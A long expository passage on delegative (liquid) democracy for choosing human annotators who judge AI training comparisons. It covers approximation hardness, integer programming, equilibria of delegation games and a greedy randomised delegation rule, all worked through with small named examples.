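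| Version | Meaning for annotators | Share of OPT that a fast method guarantees | Limit unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Mutual trust, all or nothing | 80.3% | 99.6% |
| Node-weighted | The same, but serving some annotators counts for more | 64% | 92.9% |
| Edge-weighted | Mutual trust in degrees | 50% | 90.9% |

Chen and colleagues are best known for a guarantee of 71 per cent, which others later raised to the 80.3 per cent in the first row. Neither figure applies to delegation in general, because both hold only when trust is mutual and all or nothing. Annotators' trust can be one-sided, as when they trust a pharmacist who has never heard of them, and it can vary in degree, as when they trust one colleague a little more than another.

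How close a fast method can come to the best result also depends on whether the planner counts dissatisfied voters or satisfied ones. Suppose 20 well-chosen judges would be enough for a pool of 1,000, with the other 980 satisfied. A method that needs 100 judges uses five times as many as necessary, yet it still satisfies 900 people, or 92 per cent of the maximum. Papasotiropoulos proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can in general keep the number of dissatisfied voters much below ln n times the minimum, which is about seven times the minimum for a pool of 1,000. A fast method can, however, satisfy a constant share of the largest possible number of voters. A developer who pays for every judgement may care about the number of judges as well as the number of satisfied voters. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy*, by Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, studies a planner who has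 a budget for the costs of voting and delegating and must leave every voter represented.

### A quick way to reach a third of the optimum

For the node-weighted problem, Chen and colleagues describe a simple method that links everyone into a tree, colours its levels alternately with two colours, and has the people in the colour group with the greater total weight delegate to those in the other. The same idea guarantees a third of the optimal value for delegation when trust is one-sided and comes in degrees.

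The planner draws an arrow from each annotator i to their favourite, the person j for whom u_ij is largest. Annotators who most prefer to judge for themselves point to themselves, and they will judge regardless of what the others do. Let F be the sum of everyone's utility from their favourite. Nobody can get more utility than their favourite gives them, so F is at least as large as OPT.

The planner wants to colour each annotator red or blue so that every arrow joins a red annotator to a blue one. Only a loop with an odd number of people, three or more, can prevent this. The planner deletes the arrow with the smallest utility from each such loop. That arrow has at most a third of the loop's utility, because the loop has at least three arrows. The colouring then works, and the remaining arrows have a total utility of at least 2F/3.

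The planner compares two plans. In one, the reds delegate along their arrows and the blues judge, and in the other they swap roles. Anyone whose arrow the planner deleted judges in both. Exactly one plan uses each remaining arrow between two people, and in that plan the person it points to judges. The welfare of the two plans therefore totals at least 2F/3, so the better plan has at least F/3, which is at least OPT/3. The procedure takes little longer than reading the list of utilities.

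For the six annotators, F is 5, because everyone except Emil has someone they trust, and there is no odd loop to break. Suppose Emil, Ada and Chen are red and the other three are blue. Letting the blues delegate to Emil gives a total welfare of 3, and letting Ada and Chen delegate to Bo gives 2. The planner chooses the first plan and gets three quarters of OPT. The second plan can be improved, because Dara and Farid judge although nobody delegates to them. If they delegate to Emil, total welfare rises from 2 to 4, which is OPT.

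When trust is mutual, the same method guarantees half of OPT. Utility then never falls along the arrows from one annotator to the next, so a loop of three or more can arise only from ties, and a consistent tie-breaking rule prevents it. When trust is one-sided, such loops can arise without ties. Suppose Ada trusts only Bo, Bo trusts only Chen and Chen trusts only Ada, with judging again worth 0. F is 3, but OPT is only 1, because each delegator needs a favourite who judges. No method can therefore guarantee more than a third of F, so proving a better guarantee requires comparing the result with OPT itself.

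One such guarantee relies on the diminishing returns from extra judges. An additional judge is worth less to delegators who already have a good one, and an annotator who stops delegating to become a judge loses more if their delegate was good. In 2012 Buchbinder, Feldman, Naor and Schwartz published a fast randomised method for maximising any non-negative function with this property. When applied to W(D), it finds a set D whose value averages at least half of OPT, even when trust is one-sided.

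The method keeps two provisional groups of judges, one that starts empty and one that starts with everybody. For each annotator in turn, the planner calculates how much adding them to the small group would raise its welfare and how much removing them from the large group would raise its welfare. The planner then does one or the other, with probabilities proportional to the two gains, counting a negative gain as zero. After the last annotator, the two groups are identical. If the planner takes the six annotators in alphabetical order, the method selects Bo and Emil without any random draws.

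### Solving actual cases

A guarantee has to hold for every possible pool of annotators, but a developer only needs to find the best delegates for one pool. If that pool has 20 members, there are about a million possible sets of delegates, and a computer can try them all. For larger pools, the developer can write the problem as an integer program, a standard format that fast general-purpose software can solve. The program uses a variable x_ij that is 1 if j is the final delegate of i, and 0 otherwise.

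Maximise the sum of u_ij × x_ij over all i and j, subject to two conditions:

- for each i, the x_ij add up to 1;
- for all i and j, x_ij ≤ x_jj.

The first condition gives everyone exactly one final delegate. The second requires every final delegate to be someone who judges. With 200 annotators, there are 40,000 variables.

The software usually starts by allowing fractions, so that an annotator can half judge and half delegate. This version is easy to solve, and its maximum is an upper limit on OPT. For the six annotators the limit is 4, which Bo and Emil reach, so they are the best choice. For the three annotators who trust one another in a circle, the limit is 1.5, but OPT is 1. The software then splits the problem into two branches, one where Ada judges and one where she doesn't, and keeps splitting them in the same way. It discards any branch whose upper limit is no better than a solution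 it has already found. In the worst cases the number of branches grows extremely fast, as expected for an NP-hard problem, but in many moderate cases the software can discard most of them early.

A developer who runs out of time can still tell how far below OPT the best solution found so far could be. If that solution has a welfare of 97 and the upper limit is 100, its welfare is at least 97 per cent of OPT. This is consistent with the limit of 10/11, which applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible pool.

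Researchers have used integer programming on a close relative of this problem. In *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), each delegator can name several acceptable delegates, and a planner picks one of them to keep the largest weight as small as possible. Even getting within a factor of ½ log₂ n of the optimum is NP-hard, but the researchers used mixed integer linear programming as an exact method and compared the optimal weights with those from faster methods. The evidence is indirect because their objective was not total welfare, but their problem is harder to approximate than this one.

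He and Liang show that, when trust is mutual and all-or-nothing, the problem also gets easier if annotators trust many others. If the least-connected annotator's number of links grows with the pool, though more slowly than the pool itself, the exact problem remains NP-hard, but fast methods can come as close to OPT as the planner likes.

Suppose every annotator fully trusts at least 20 others, whether or not they trust that annotator back. The planner picks each annotator as a judge with probability 0.145. The chance that neither a given annotator nor any of 20 people they trust is picked is 0.855^21, or about 4 per cent, and anyone in that position also becomes a judge. On average, only about 18 per cent of the pool has to judge, and everyone else has a delegate they fully trust.

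Annotators who work from home for a contractor may hardly know one another, so each may trust only a few others. That isn't necessarily a problem either, because Papasotiropoulos gives an exact method that is fast when the network of approvals resembles a tree (has low "treewidth"). The harder pools lie between these extremes, where each person has few links but the links form many overlapping loops. For those, the developer can use integer programming instead.

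Speed matters less here than in many computing problems, because a developer would need to choose judges only once for each class of prompts and each round of training. A calculation that ran overnight would be acceptable. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, takes a similar view of hard problems in general, arguing that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP, while the mathematical question remains open.

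None of this extends automatically to questions with a correct answer, because maximising accuracy is a separate problem with its own hardness result.

### What a planner would have to know and enforce

For most pools, a developer could probably find a good set of judges if it had the utilities, but collecting them would be harder. Fifty annotators have 2,500 utilities, including the 50 for judging personally, and these may vary by topic. The developer could instead ask each annotator for a short list of people they trust, as in the approval model, and assign everyone else a utility of 0. This would be far less work, but it would lose the differences in how much annotators trust each person and underrate colleagues they have never met.

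The planner would also have to assign people to roles they might not choose. On the account in which annotators have authority, this defeats much of the purpose, because annotators would no longer pick their own representatives. Assigning roles would be easier to defend as a way of dividing up paid work. Papasotiropoulos accepts that the group can be better off if someone votes despite not wanting to, because the benefit to the people who rely on them may outweigh the voter's loss. In the optimum, for example, Bo has to judge for Ada and Chen at a utility of 0, although Bo would get a utility of 1 by delegating to Emil and would be free to do so under delegative voting.

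## Whether self-interested delegation settles down

If Bo delegates to Emil, the six annotators reach a stable outcome, where nobody can gain by changing their choice again. Its total welfare is 3, a quarter less than the optimum. But some groups never settle, and in others the only stable outcome loses almost all of the possible welfare.

### Three annotators who never settle

Noel and colleagues give an example with three annotators. Ada's favourite delegate is Bo, Bo's is Chen and Chen's is Ada.

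| | If Ada judges | If Bo judges | If Chen judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's utility | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Bo's utility | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Chen's utility | 1 | 0 | ½ |

A pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. This group has none, because somebody can always gain by changing their choice. If nobody judges, all three have a utility of 0, and if only one person judges, one of the other two has a utility of 0. Anyone with 0 can get ½ by judging. If two or three people judge, at least one of them has a favourite who is also judging, and can go from ½ to 1 by delegating to that favourite.

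Suppose all three start out judging and then change their choices one at a time. Ada delegates to Bo. Bo then delegates to Chen, which carries Ada's vote to Chen, so Ada takes her vote back and judges. Chen delegates to Ada, which carries Bo's vote to Ada, so Bo takes his vote back and judges. Ada delegates to Bo again, which carries Chen's vote to Bo, so Chen takes that vote back and judges. The delegations are now the same as they were after Ada's first move. If a developer closed delegation at a fixed time, the choice of judges would depend on who happened to move last.

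### What happens if annotators choose at random

Every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. To describe one here, we replace the ½ for judging with a number δ between 0 and 1, and write a, b and c for the probabilities that Ada, Bo and Chen judge.

Ada gets δ from judging. If Ada delegates to Bo, Ada gets 1 when Bo judges. When Bo delegates instead, the vote ends with Chen or in a cycle, and Ada gets 0. Delegating to Bo is therefore worth b on average. Delegating to Chen is never worth more than b, since it helps Ada only if Chen delegates to Bo and Bo judges. So Ada only needs to compare b with δ. By the same reasoning, Bo compares c with δ, and Chen compares a with δ.

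- If b is larger than δ, Ada never judges. Chen can't rely on Ada, so Chen always judges. Bo then always delegates to Chen, which makes b equal to 0, a contradiction.
- If b is smaller than δ, Ada always judges and Chen always delegates to Ada. Bo can't rely on Chen, so Bo always judges, which makes b equal to 1, another contradiction.

So b must equal δ, and a and c must too, by the same argument. In the only equilibrium, each annotator judges with probability δ and otherwise delegates to their favourite. Each has an expected utility of δ, for a total of 3δ. The highest possible total is 1 + 2δ, which the group reaches if Ada and Bo judge and Chen delegates to Ada.

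| δ | Welfare in equilibrium | OPT | Share of OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 3% |

When δ is 0.01, all three delegate at once 97 per cent of the time, and their delegations form a cycle. The price of stability is the share of OPT that the best equilibrium reaches in the worst possible game. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the price of stability for exact equilibria is 0.

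### A looser kind of equilibrium

Noel and colleagues recover a welfare guarantee by letting annotators settle for a choice that is nearly their best. In an ε-equilibrium, every annotator i satisfies

i's expected utility ≥ (1 − ε) × the most i could expect by changing only their own choice.

With ε = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium, and with ε = 1 it requires nothing.

The guarantee is multiplicative, so it limits the share of their best result that an annotator can miss, regardless of the absolute amount. Take δ = 0.01, and suppose Ada judges, Chen delegates to Ada and Bo delegates to Chen. Total welfare is 1.01, or 99 per cent of OPT. Only Bo could do better, by 0.01. A definition that ignored gains of up to 0.01 would count this as stable. But Bo has a utility of 0, which is less than any positive share of 0.01, so this isn't an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

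The main theorem of Noel and colleagues is that, for every ε from 0 to 1, every delegation game has an ε-equilibrium with total welfare of at least ε·OPT. A particular group can do far better than this guarantee. Suppose, again with δ = 0.01, that Bo always judges, Chen always delegates to Ada, and Ada judges 2 per cent of the time and otherwise delegates to Bo. Ada expects 0.9802, which is within 2 per cent of the 1 that Ada could get by always delegating. Bo expects 0.01 and Chen 0.02, and neither can do better. Total welfare is 1.0102, or 99 per cent of OPT, although the theorem guarantees only 2 per cent for ε = 0.02. The collapse to 3 per cent thus depends on everyone pursuing even the smallest gain. Nearly all of the recovered welfare goes to Ada, however.

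### The proof

Let D* be the set of judges in an optimal pattern of stars. The proof requires every member of D* to judge with probability at least ε and leaves everyone else free to choose. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, then shows that there is a set of choices in which each annotator does as well as this restriction allows, given what the others do. The theorem applies because any mixture of permitted choices is also permitted, and because expected utilities change continuously with the probabilities.

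These choices form an ε-equilibrium. Annotators outside D* face no restriction, so they already make their best choice. Suppose a member of D* could get utility U by breaking the rule. The rule still lets them judge with probability ε and do whatever gives U the rest of the time, which is worth at least (1 − ε)U because utilities are never negative. Their actual choice is worth at least as much.

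The choices also have total welfare of at least ε·OPT. Each judge j in D* judges with probability at least ε and so gets at least ε·u_jj. An annotator i who delegates to j in the optimal pattern could also delegate to j here and get at least ε·u_ij, so i's actual choice must be worth at least that much. Summing these lower bounds over all annotators gives ε·OPT.

### Why no better promise is possible

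Suppose Ada and Bo each have a utility of 0.01 if Ada judges for them and 0 otherwise. Another 100 annotators each have a utility of 1 if Bo judges for them and 0 otherwise. OPT is 100.01, reached when Ada and Bo both judge.

In an ε-equilibrium, Ada must judge with probability at least 1 − ε, because Ada gets nothing otherwise. Bo always does best by delegating to Ada and must get at least 1 − ε of the utility that would give, so Bo can judge with probability at most ε. The 100 others then expect at most ε each, so total welfare is at most 100ε + 0.02. With ε = ½, that is 50.02, almost exactly half of OPT. Making Ada's and Bo's utilities smaller brings the share of OPT arbitrarily close to ε. The price of stability for ε-equilibria is therefore exactly ε.

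The group loses half its welfare here because Bo won't give up 0.01. A developer that pays its annotators could offer Bo a bonus for judging worth slightly more than 0.01, which would make the optimum an exact equilibrium. But if Ada's judgement were worth 1 to Bo, the group's loss would be about as large, and the bonus would have to be 100 times bigger.

### What ε = ½ means for one annotator

Setting ε = ½ guarantees one half for both total welfare and each annotator's own result. In the proof's construction for the three annotators with δ = 0.01, Ada tosses a coin to decide whether to judge or delegate to Bo, Bo judges, and Chen delegates to Ada. Ada expects 0.505, Chen 0.5 and Bo 0.01.

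Ada could nearly double that 0.505 by always delegating to Bo. Chen's vote would then always end with Bo, so Chen would go back to judging and the cycle would start again. A ½-equilibrium might last if changing delegates took some effort, or if the annotators had agreed to it and kept their word. It is a poor prediction of what people would do if they could switch with one click and cared only about their own utility.

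The coin toss is less of a problem, because an annotator with 1,000 comparisons could judge a random half and delegate the rest. According to Noel and colleagues, the guarantee also holds if the game repeats with different utilities for each topic, if some votes start with more weight than others, and if annotators divide their vote among several delegates.

A developer couldn't easily put the theorem into practice, however. It guarantees that a good ε-equilibrium exists, but the construction starts from D*, which is NP-hard to find, and then requires computing a fixed point. Noel and colleagues leave open whether a fast method could match the guarantee. The proof also works with any other set of judges D in place of D*, and then guarantees a welfare of at least ε·W(D), so using a nearly optimal set would weaken the guarantee only slightly. The fixed point would still be hard to find, and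 annotators have no reason to reach it by themselves, because some would rather break the rule that defines it.

### When fixed choices can be stable

*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) treats pure equilibria as the better model of practice because platforms usually ask people to name one definite delegate. *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network* (Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau, 2019) examines when such equilibria exist. In its model, each person ranks the possible final delegates, along with voting themselves and abstaining, and can delegate directly only to people they are linked to in a network.

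If everyone is linked to everyone and nobody prefers abstaining to judging, a group of judges can be stable exactly when no judge would rather delegate to another judge and everyone else would rather delegate to at least one of the judges than judge personally. Deciding whether a stable group exists is NP-hard, even if nobody has more than five links or would accept more than four people as delegates.

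If the network is a tree, meaning it is connected and has no loops, a pure equilibrium exists whatever people's preferences are. Escoffier and colleagues also prove that any connected network with a loop has no pure equilibrium for some preferences, because the people in the loop could have preferences like those of Ada, Bo and Chen. The reporting lines in a company usually form a tree, so a developer could guarantee a stable pattern by letting annotators delegate only to their direct manager or direct reports. This would invite the pressure from superiors that threatens free delegation, and votes could pass between annotators in different teams only through their managers.

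Even when an equilibrium exists, annotators may not reach it. On a chain of five people, which is a tree, they can keep changing forever even if each always makes the best change available. In another case, whether they settle depends on where they start. Ada and Bo trust each other, and each would rather delegate to the other than judge. Chen, Dara and Emil all like Ada best and don't trust Bo. Among themselves, each trusts only the next person in a circle. If Ada judges and everyone else delegates to Ada, nobody wants to change. But if Ada has already delegated to Bo, Ada never changes, and Chen, Dara and Emil keep changing their choices without settling.

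A platform that knew of an equilibrium could guide people to it. Escoffier and colleagues show that, when everyone can delegate to everyone, the platform can do this by starting with everybody judging and then letting people choose in turn, with the intended judges last. In the example, the platform would ask Ada last, after Bo and the other three had delegated.

Stability is easier to achieve if preferences have some structure. Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2018), in *Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences*, suppose that each voter accepts anyone whose views lie within some distance of their own, which can differ between voters. An equilibrium then always exists. We can construct one by making the least tolerant voter a judge, setting aside everyone who accepts that judge, and repeating with those who remain. Voters also eventually reach an equilibrium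 if they always make their best change. This is encouraging for delegation on moral questions, where annotators might well choose people with similar views.

On factual questions, annotators want a delegate who is right. In *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018) assign each voter an accuracy and an amount of effort that voting takes. Voters who delegate get their final delegate's accuracy, while those who vote get their own accuracy minus the effort. If the same answer is right for everyone, a pure equilibrium always exists, because voters agree on which delegates are better and so their preferences can't form a cycle.

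The person everyone delegates to in equilibrium need not be the most accurate judge. Suppose a pharmacist is right 90 per cent of the time and a colleague 75 per cent, but the burden of judging is 0.3 for the pharmacist and only 0.05 for the colleague. The value of judging, accuracy minus burden, is then 0.6 for the pharmacist and 0.7 for the colleague. If it is below 0.7 for everyone else too, there is an equilibrium in which the whole group, including the pharmacist, delegates to the colleague.

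### Default delegates and 20,000 random groups

Brill and colleagues change delegation so that each voter names a default delegate, whose vote counts for them only when they don't take part themselves. Each voter has a fixed probability of taking part, and nobody knows in advance who will. This resembles a pool of annotators who work in shifts, where an absent annotator's vote passes along the chain of delegates to the first person on duty.

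Each voter has a position on a line from 0 to 1 and a tolerance. A voter's utility is their tolerance minus their distance from whoever votes on their behalf, or 0 if no one along their delegation chain votes. A voter is therefore better off with no delegate than with one who is farther away than their tolerance.

Brill and colleagues generated 20,000 random groups of up to 100 voters, giving everyone in a group the same tolerance. They started each group from random delegations and let voters switch to their best option one at a time. Every group reached a pure equilibrium. They also found equilibria in several hundred groups whose members had different tolerances.

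Nevertheless, they prove that some groups have no pure equilibrium. One of their examples has four voters, here with the names of annotators.

| Annotator | Position | Chance of taking part | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 40% | 1 |
| Bo | 0.05 | 5% | 0 |
| Chen | 0.1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Dara | 0.5 | 40% | 0 |

Bo and Dara accept nobody else, so only Ada and Chen name a delegate. If Chen names Bo, Ada does best by naming Chen, through whom Ada's vote can reach Bo. Chen then prefers Ada, who takes part far more often than Bo. With Ada and Chen naming each other, Ada's vote can no longer reach Bo, so Ada switches to Dara. Chen's vote could now pass through Ada to Dara, who is beyond Chen's tolerance, so Chen goes back to Bo and the cycle repeats. Another counterexample has four voters with equal tolerances, so delegation may never settle down even in the kind of group used in the 20,000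 trials.

Such failures must be rare among groups generated in this way. If they occurred in more than about one in 6,700 groups, the chance of seeing none in 20,000 would be below 5 per cent. But real annotators may not resemble random points on a line, and trust in a pharmacist's knowledge has little to do with how similar the pharmacist's opinions are to one's own.

The equilibria also had high welfare. In the groups where the researchers measured it, average welfare was at least 97.6 per cent of an upper limit on the optimum, compared with about half without delegation. They also prove that welfare in the worst equilibrium is at least p times the optimum, where p is the lowest probability of taking part. Delegation cycles do little harm in this model, because the votes in a cycle are lost only if all its members are absent. If a cycle has five members who each take part 30 per cent of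 the time, its votes are lost 17 per cent of the time.

The default model's result differs from the near-total loss in the game of Noel and colleagues because its voters don't choose whether to take part, and their own vote always serves them best. In the other game, an annotator may prefer to leave the work to someone else, and if everyone does so, nobody judges. The default model is closer to annotation if shifts determine who works, while the game of Noel and colleagues fits better if annotators may skip any comparison they find tedious.

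Shorter chains can prevent the problem in both models. Brill and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium always exists if chains are limited to two people. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) also obtains equilibria, in a game where voters can have several delegates and long chains carry a penalty. With a limit of two people, the first three annotators would settle as soon as Ada delegated to Bo. Bo could no longer delegate to Chen, and Chen would judge. Total welfare would be 1 + 2δ, the optimum, but Bo would have to keep judging just because Ada moved first.

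### If the platform assigns the delegates

Grossi and colleagues distinguish decentralised delegation, which arises from people's own decisions, from centralised delegation, which an authority coordinates. If a platform assigns delegates, whether the assignment is an equilibrium matters only if annotators can revoke or change their delegations, because the assignment then lasts only while they have no reason to do so.

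In an optimal assignment of stars, no delegator would gain by becoming a judge or switching to another judge. Such a change would not affect anyone else's utility, so if the delegator gained, total welfare would rise, which is impossible at the optimum. If the assignment is not optimal, some delegators may want to make such a change, but each change that benefits a delegator also raises total welfare. Delegators may also change their minds about a delegate after seeing how that person judges, and the platform would then have to update the assignment.

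The harmful departures are those of judges like Bo, who gain by delegating while the people who rely on them lose. A platform could therefore let delegators leave whenever they like and pay judges to commit to a whole round of training. This amounts to the rule in the proof of Noel and colleagues with ε = 1, so an optimal set of judges would achieve the full OPT. Delegators would also keep the right of recall that the reply to Rousseau depends on.

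## What greedy delegation guarantees

Paying judges to commit works only if the developer knows who should judge, and finding the best judges requires everyone's utilities and a hard calculation. Noel and colleagues also describe a greedy rule that requires neither. Each annotator judges with probability p and otherwise delegates to their favourite, the person they would most like as a final delegate. The researchers call this the "narcissistic-avaricious" algorithm. It is narcissistic because annotators judge as if they belonged to the optimal group of judges, and avaricious because they delegate to whoever would serve them best without considering what that person will do.

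With greedy delegation, a pool of 50 annotators would have to name 50 favourites, one each, instead of reporting 2,500 utilities, and they could follow the rule without a planner. Annotators whose first choice is to judge for themselves always do so, as do those who gain nothing from any delegate, like Emil in the six-annotator example.

### Why annotators need a coin

If p = 0, everyone always delegates to their favourite. Ada, Bo and Chen, who trust one another in a circle, then form a delegation cycle, so nobody judges and total welfare is 0. They could reach 1 + 2δ, where δ is each annotator's utility from judging.

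Popular delegates who would rather not judge cause a similar problem, even without a cycle. In an earlier example, 100 annotators each had a utility of 1 if Bo judged and 0 otherwise, while Ada and Bo each had 0.01 if Ada judged. If Bo always delegates to Ada, the 100 annotators' votes pass to her along with his, and total welfare falls from 100.01 to 0.02.

With p = 1, everyone judges and nobody benefits from a delegate. In the six-annotator example, total welfare would again be 0. A coin toss between judging and delegating avoids both extremes.

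### The proof

Take an annotator i whose favourite is someone else, and write i* for the favourite. Annotator i delegates with probability 1 − p, and i*, who tosses a separate coin, judges with probability p. Both happen with probability p(1 − p), and i then gets u_ii*. Utilities are never negative, so whatever happens the rest of the time can't reduce this amount:

i's expected utility ≥ p(1 − p) × u_ii*.

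Annotators who are their own favourites always judge, so they get all of u_ii*. Nobody can get more than their favourite would give them by changing their choice. Everyone therefore gets at least a fraction p(1 − p) of their best possible result, so these choices form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1 − p(1 − p).

Adding up the inequalities shows that total welfare is at least p(1 − p)·F, where F is the sum of everyone's utility from their favourite. Since F is at least OPT, total welfare is guaranteed to be at least p(1 − p)·OPT.

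The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼. A fair coin therefore gives the strongest version of both guarantees, with ε = ¾ and a quarter of OPT.

The existence theorem of Noel and colleagues gives much stronger guarantees. With ε = ¾, some set of choices reaches three quarters of OPT, three times the greedy rule's guarantee. With ε = ¼, some set of choices matches the greedy rule's quarter of OPT while giving everyone at least three quarters of their best result, instead of one quarter. But the theorem's construction starts from the optimal judges and makes them judge more often. Under the greedy rule, a judge tosses the same coin whether 100 people rely on them or nobody does.

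No proof could give the greedy rule a better guarantee in general. In the example with Bo's 100 followers, each follower delegates half the time, and Bo is judging on half of those occasions. Total welfare is 25.015, almost exactly a quarter of OPT.

The guarantee for each person can be just as tight. Suppose Chen gets 1 if Bo judges, 0.99 if Dara judges and 0 otherwise. Dara always judges, while Bo delegates half the time to someone Chen doesn't trust. Chen's expected payoff is 0.25 under the greedy rule, but Chen could get 0.99 by always delegating to Dara.

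The guarantee improves if annotators don't much mind judging. The proof leaves out the utility u_ii that an annotator gets from judging, which adds p·u_ii to their expected utility. Suppose every annotator gets at least a fraction c as much utility from judging as from their favourite. Each annotator's expected utility is then at least p(1 − p) + pc times the utility they get from their favourite. The best choice is p = (1 + c)/2, which guarantees (1 + c)²/4. With c = ½, annotators should judge three quarters of the time, and both the individual and the total guarantee rise from 25 to 56 per cent.

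### The two small groups

In the circle of three, Ada judges half the time, for a utility of δ. A quarter of the time Ada delegates and Bo judges, which gives Ada 1. In the remaining quarter both delegate, and Ada gets 0 because the vote ends with Chen or in a cycle. Ada therefore expects ¼ + δ/2, as do Bo and Chen, and the total is

¾ + 3δ/2.

This is exactly three quarters of OPT, whatever δ is. The group's only exact equilibrium has a total of 3δ, which is lower than the greedy total whenever δ is below ½. For δ = 0.01, the greedy total is 0.765 and the equilibrium total is 0.03. Each annotator in that equilibrium judges only 1 per cent of the time, so the favourite is rarely available.

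The greedy rule also shares the welfare equally, at 0.255 each. The existence theorem's construction for ε = ½ had a higher total but left Bo with almost nothing. The equal shares aren't stable, because Ada could nearly double hers by always delegating to Bo. If all three always delegated, they would all get nothing.

The rule does less well for the six annotators. Emil always judges. Bo, Dara and Farid trust Emil and get 1 whenever they delegate, which they do half the time, so they expect ½ each. Ada and Chen also delegate half the time, but they trust Bo, who judges on only half of those occasions, so they expect ¼ each. The total is 3 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 2, compared with 3 in the stable outcome and 4 at the optimum. Much of the judging is wasted because there is no cycle to break. Dara and Farid, for example, judge half the time even though they could always delegate to Emil and nobody relies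 on them.

| Probability of judging, p | Guaranteed share of OPT | Welfare of the three, δ = 0.01 (OPT 1.02) | Welfare of the six (OPT 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 0.639 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.765 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 0.651 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.03 | 0 |

Of the values in the table, p = 0 gives the six annotators the highest total, but then only Emil judges, so Ada and Chen get nothing. A developer who pays for each judgement may also prefer a lower p, because the guarantee is the same at 0.3 as at 0.7 and takes less than half the work.

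### A floor for each person

Because the proof gives each annotator a separate floor, the guarantee survives any change in how much each person counts. Suppose the developer gives annotator i an importance w_i, which can be any number from 0 upwards. Multiplying each person's inequality by w_i and adding them up gives, at p = ½,

sum of w_i × (i's expected utility) ≥ ¼ × sum of w_i × u_ii* ≥ ¼ × OPT_w,

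where OPT_w is the largest weighted welfare that any pattern of delegation can reach. The greedy rule doesn't use the w_i, so the same choices meet this guarantee for every set of weights at once. The existence theorem also covers weighted welfare, but its optimal judges, and so its construction, may change with the weights.

In the six-annotator example, suppose Ada and Chen come from a group that the pool underrepresents, so the developer counts each of them ten times. The optimum, in which Bo and Emil judge, is now worth 22. The stable outcome, in which only Emil judges, is worth 3, or 14 per cent of the optimum, because it gives Ada and Chen nothing. The greedy rule gives 6.5, or 30 per cent. If the developer gave Ada and Chen even more weight, the stable outcome's share would approach zero, while the greedy rule's could never fall below a quarter. A developer who is unsure how to weight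 different groups might accept a lower total in exchange for that guaranteed minimum.

This protection is modest, though, because an annotator whose favourite is worth only 0.2 to them might get as little as 0.05. The floor also applies only to how well delegates represent their annotators, so a minority with excellent delegates can still lose every comparison.

### When annotators misjudge whom to trust

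Annotators may be wrong about who would serve them best. Suppose that each annotator's estimate of every u_ij is off by at most η in either direction. Annotator i delegates to the person k with the highest estimate, who may not be the true favourite i*. Then

- k's true utility is at least k's estimate minus η,
- k's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for i*,
- the estimate for i* is at least u_ii* minus η.

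Putting these together, u_ik ≥ u_ii* − 2η. The factor of 2 arises because i can overrate k and underrate i* at the same time. With a fair coin, i still gets at least a quarter of u_ik. Adding up over n annotators gives

total welfare ≥ ¼ × (OPT − 2ηn).

In a pool of 100 with an OPT of 60, errors of up to 0.05 lower the guarantee from 15 to 12.5, and errors of up to 0.3 lower it to zero. In general, the guarantee disappears once 2η reaches the average utility in the optimum. If some people make larger errors than others, the sum of everyone's individual error limits replaces ηn, so a few badly mistaken annotators in a large pool lower the guarantee only slightly.

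Errors don't change an annotator's choice if their favourite is ahead of everyone else by more than 2η.

One annotator's mistake in choosing whom to trust also cannot lower another's guaranteed share. If Bo trusts the wrong person, Ada may do worse on the items where both of them delegate, but Ada's guaranteed share counts only the items that Bo judges. That share does depend on Bo judging as often as the rule requires. If Bo judges only a tenth of the time, it falls from 25 to 5 per cent.

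### From a coin to a rota

Over many comparisons, the coin flips divide the labelling among the annotators. An annotator with 1,000 comparisons would label about 500, nearly always between 450 and 550. The expected utilities then become averages over the items. If annotators trust different people on different topics, they can name a favourite for each topic and follow the rule separately within it.

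Annotators' turns have to be independent. If Ada and Bo both judge only in the morning, Ada delegates to Bo in the afternoon, when Bo isn't judging. If the three in the circle all judged only in the morning, each would have δ/2. A computer that draws each annotator's items separately would avoid this.

Such a rota closely resembles the default-delegate model of Brill and colleagues, except that their voters also consider how often a delegate takes part, which greedy annotators ignore. In one of their examples, a voter chooses a delegate who takes part 80 per cent of the time over one who is half as far away but takes part only 30 per cent of the time.

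Annotators could do something similar if they judge at different rates. Annotator i's floor from delegating to j is (1 − p_i) × p_j × u_ij, so i should choose the person with the largest p_j × u_ij. By this measure, someone worth 0.8 to i who judges half the items is a better choice than someone worth 1 who judges a tenth of them.

### Items that end in a loop

If everyone in a delegation cycle delegates the same item, nobody casts their votes on it. If Ada, Bo and Chen each flipped a fair coin to decide whether to delegate, all three would delegate on one item in eight. A cycle of two would lose its votes on a quarter of items, and a cycle of five on about 3 per cent.

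A cycle also swallows the votes of people outside it who delegate to its members. Brill and colleagues give a formula for the average number of votes that go unused in a cycle of k people:

(probability that all k members delegate) × (k + average number of votes that outsiders pass to them).

If ten more annotators have Ada as their favourite, they pass her five votes on average. The average loss is then (3 + 5)/8 = 1 vote out of 13 per comparison, but when a loss occurs, about eight votes are lost together.

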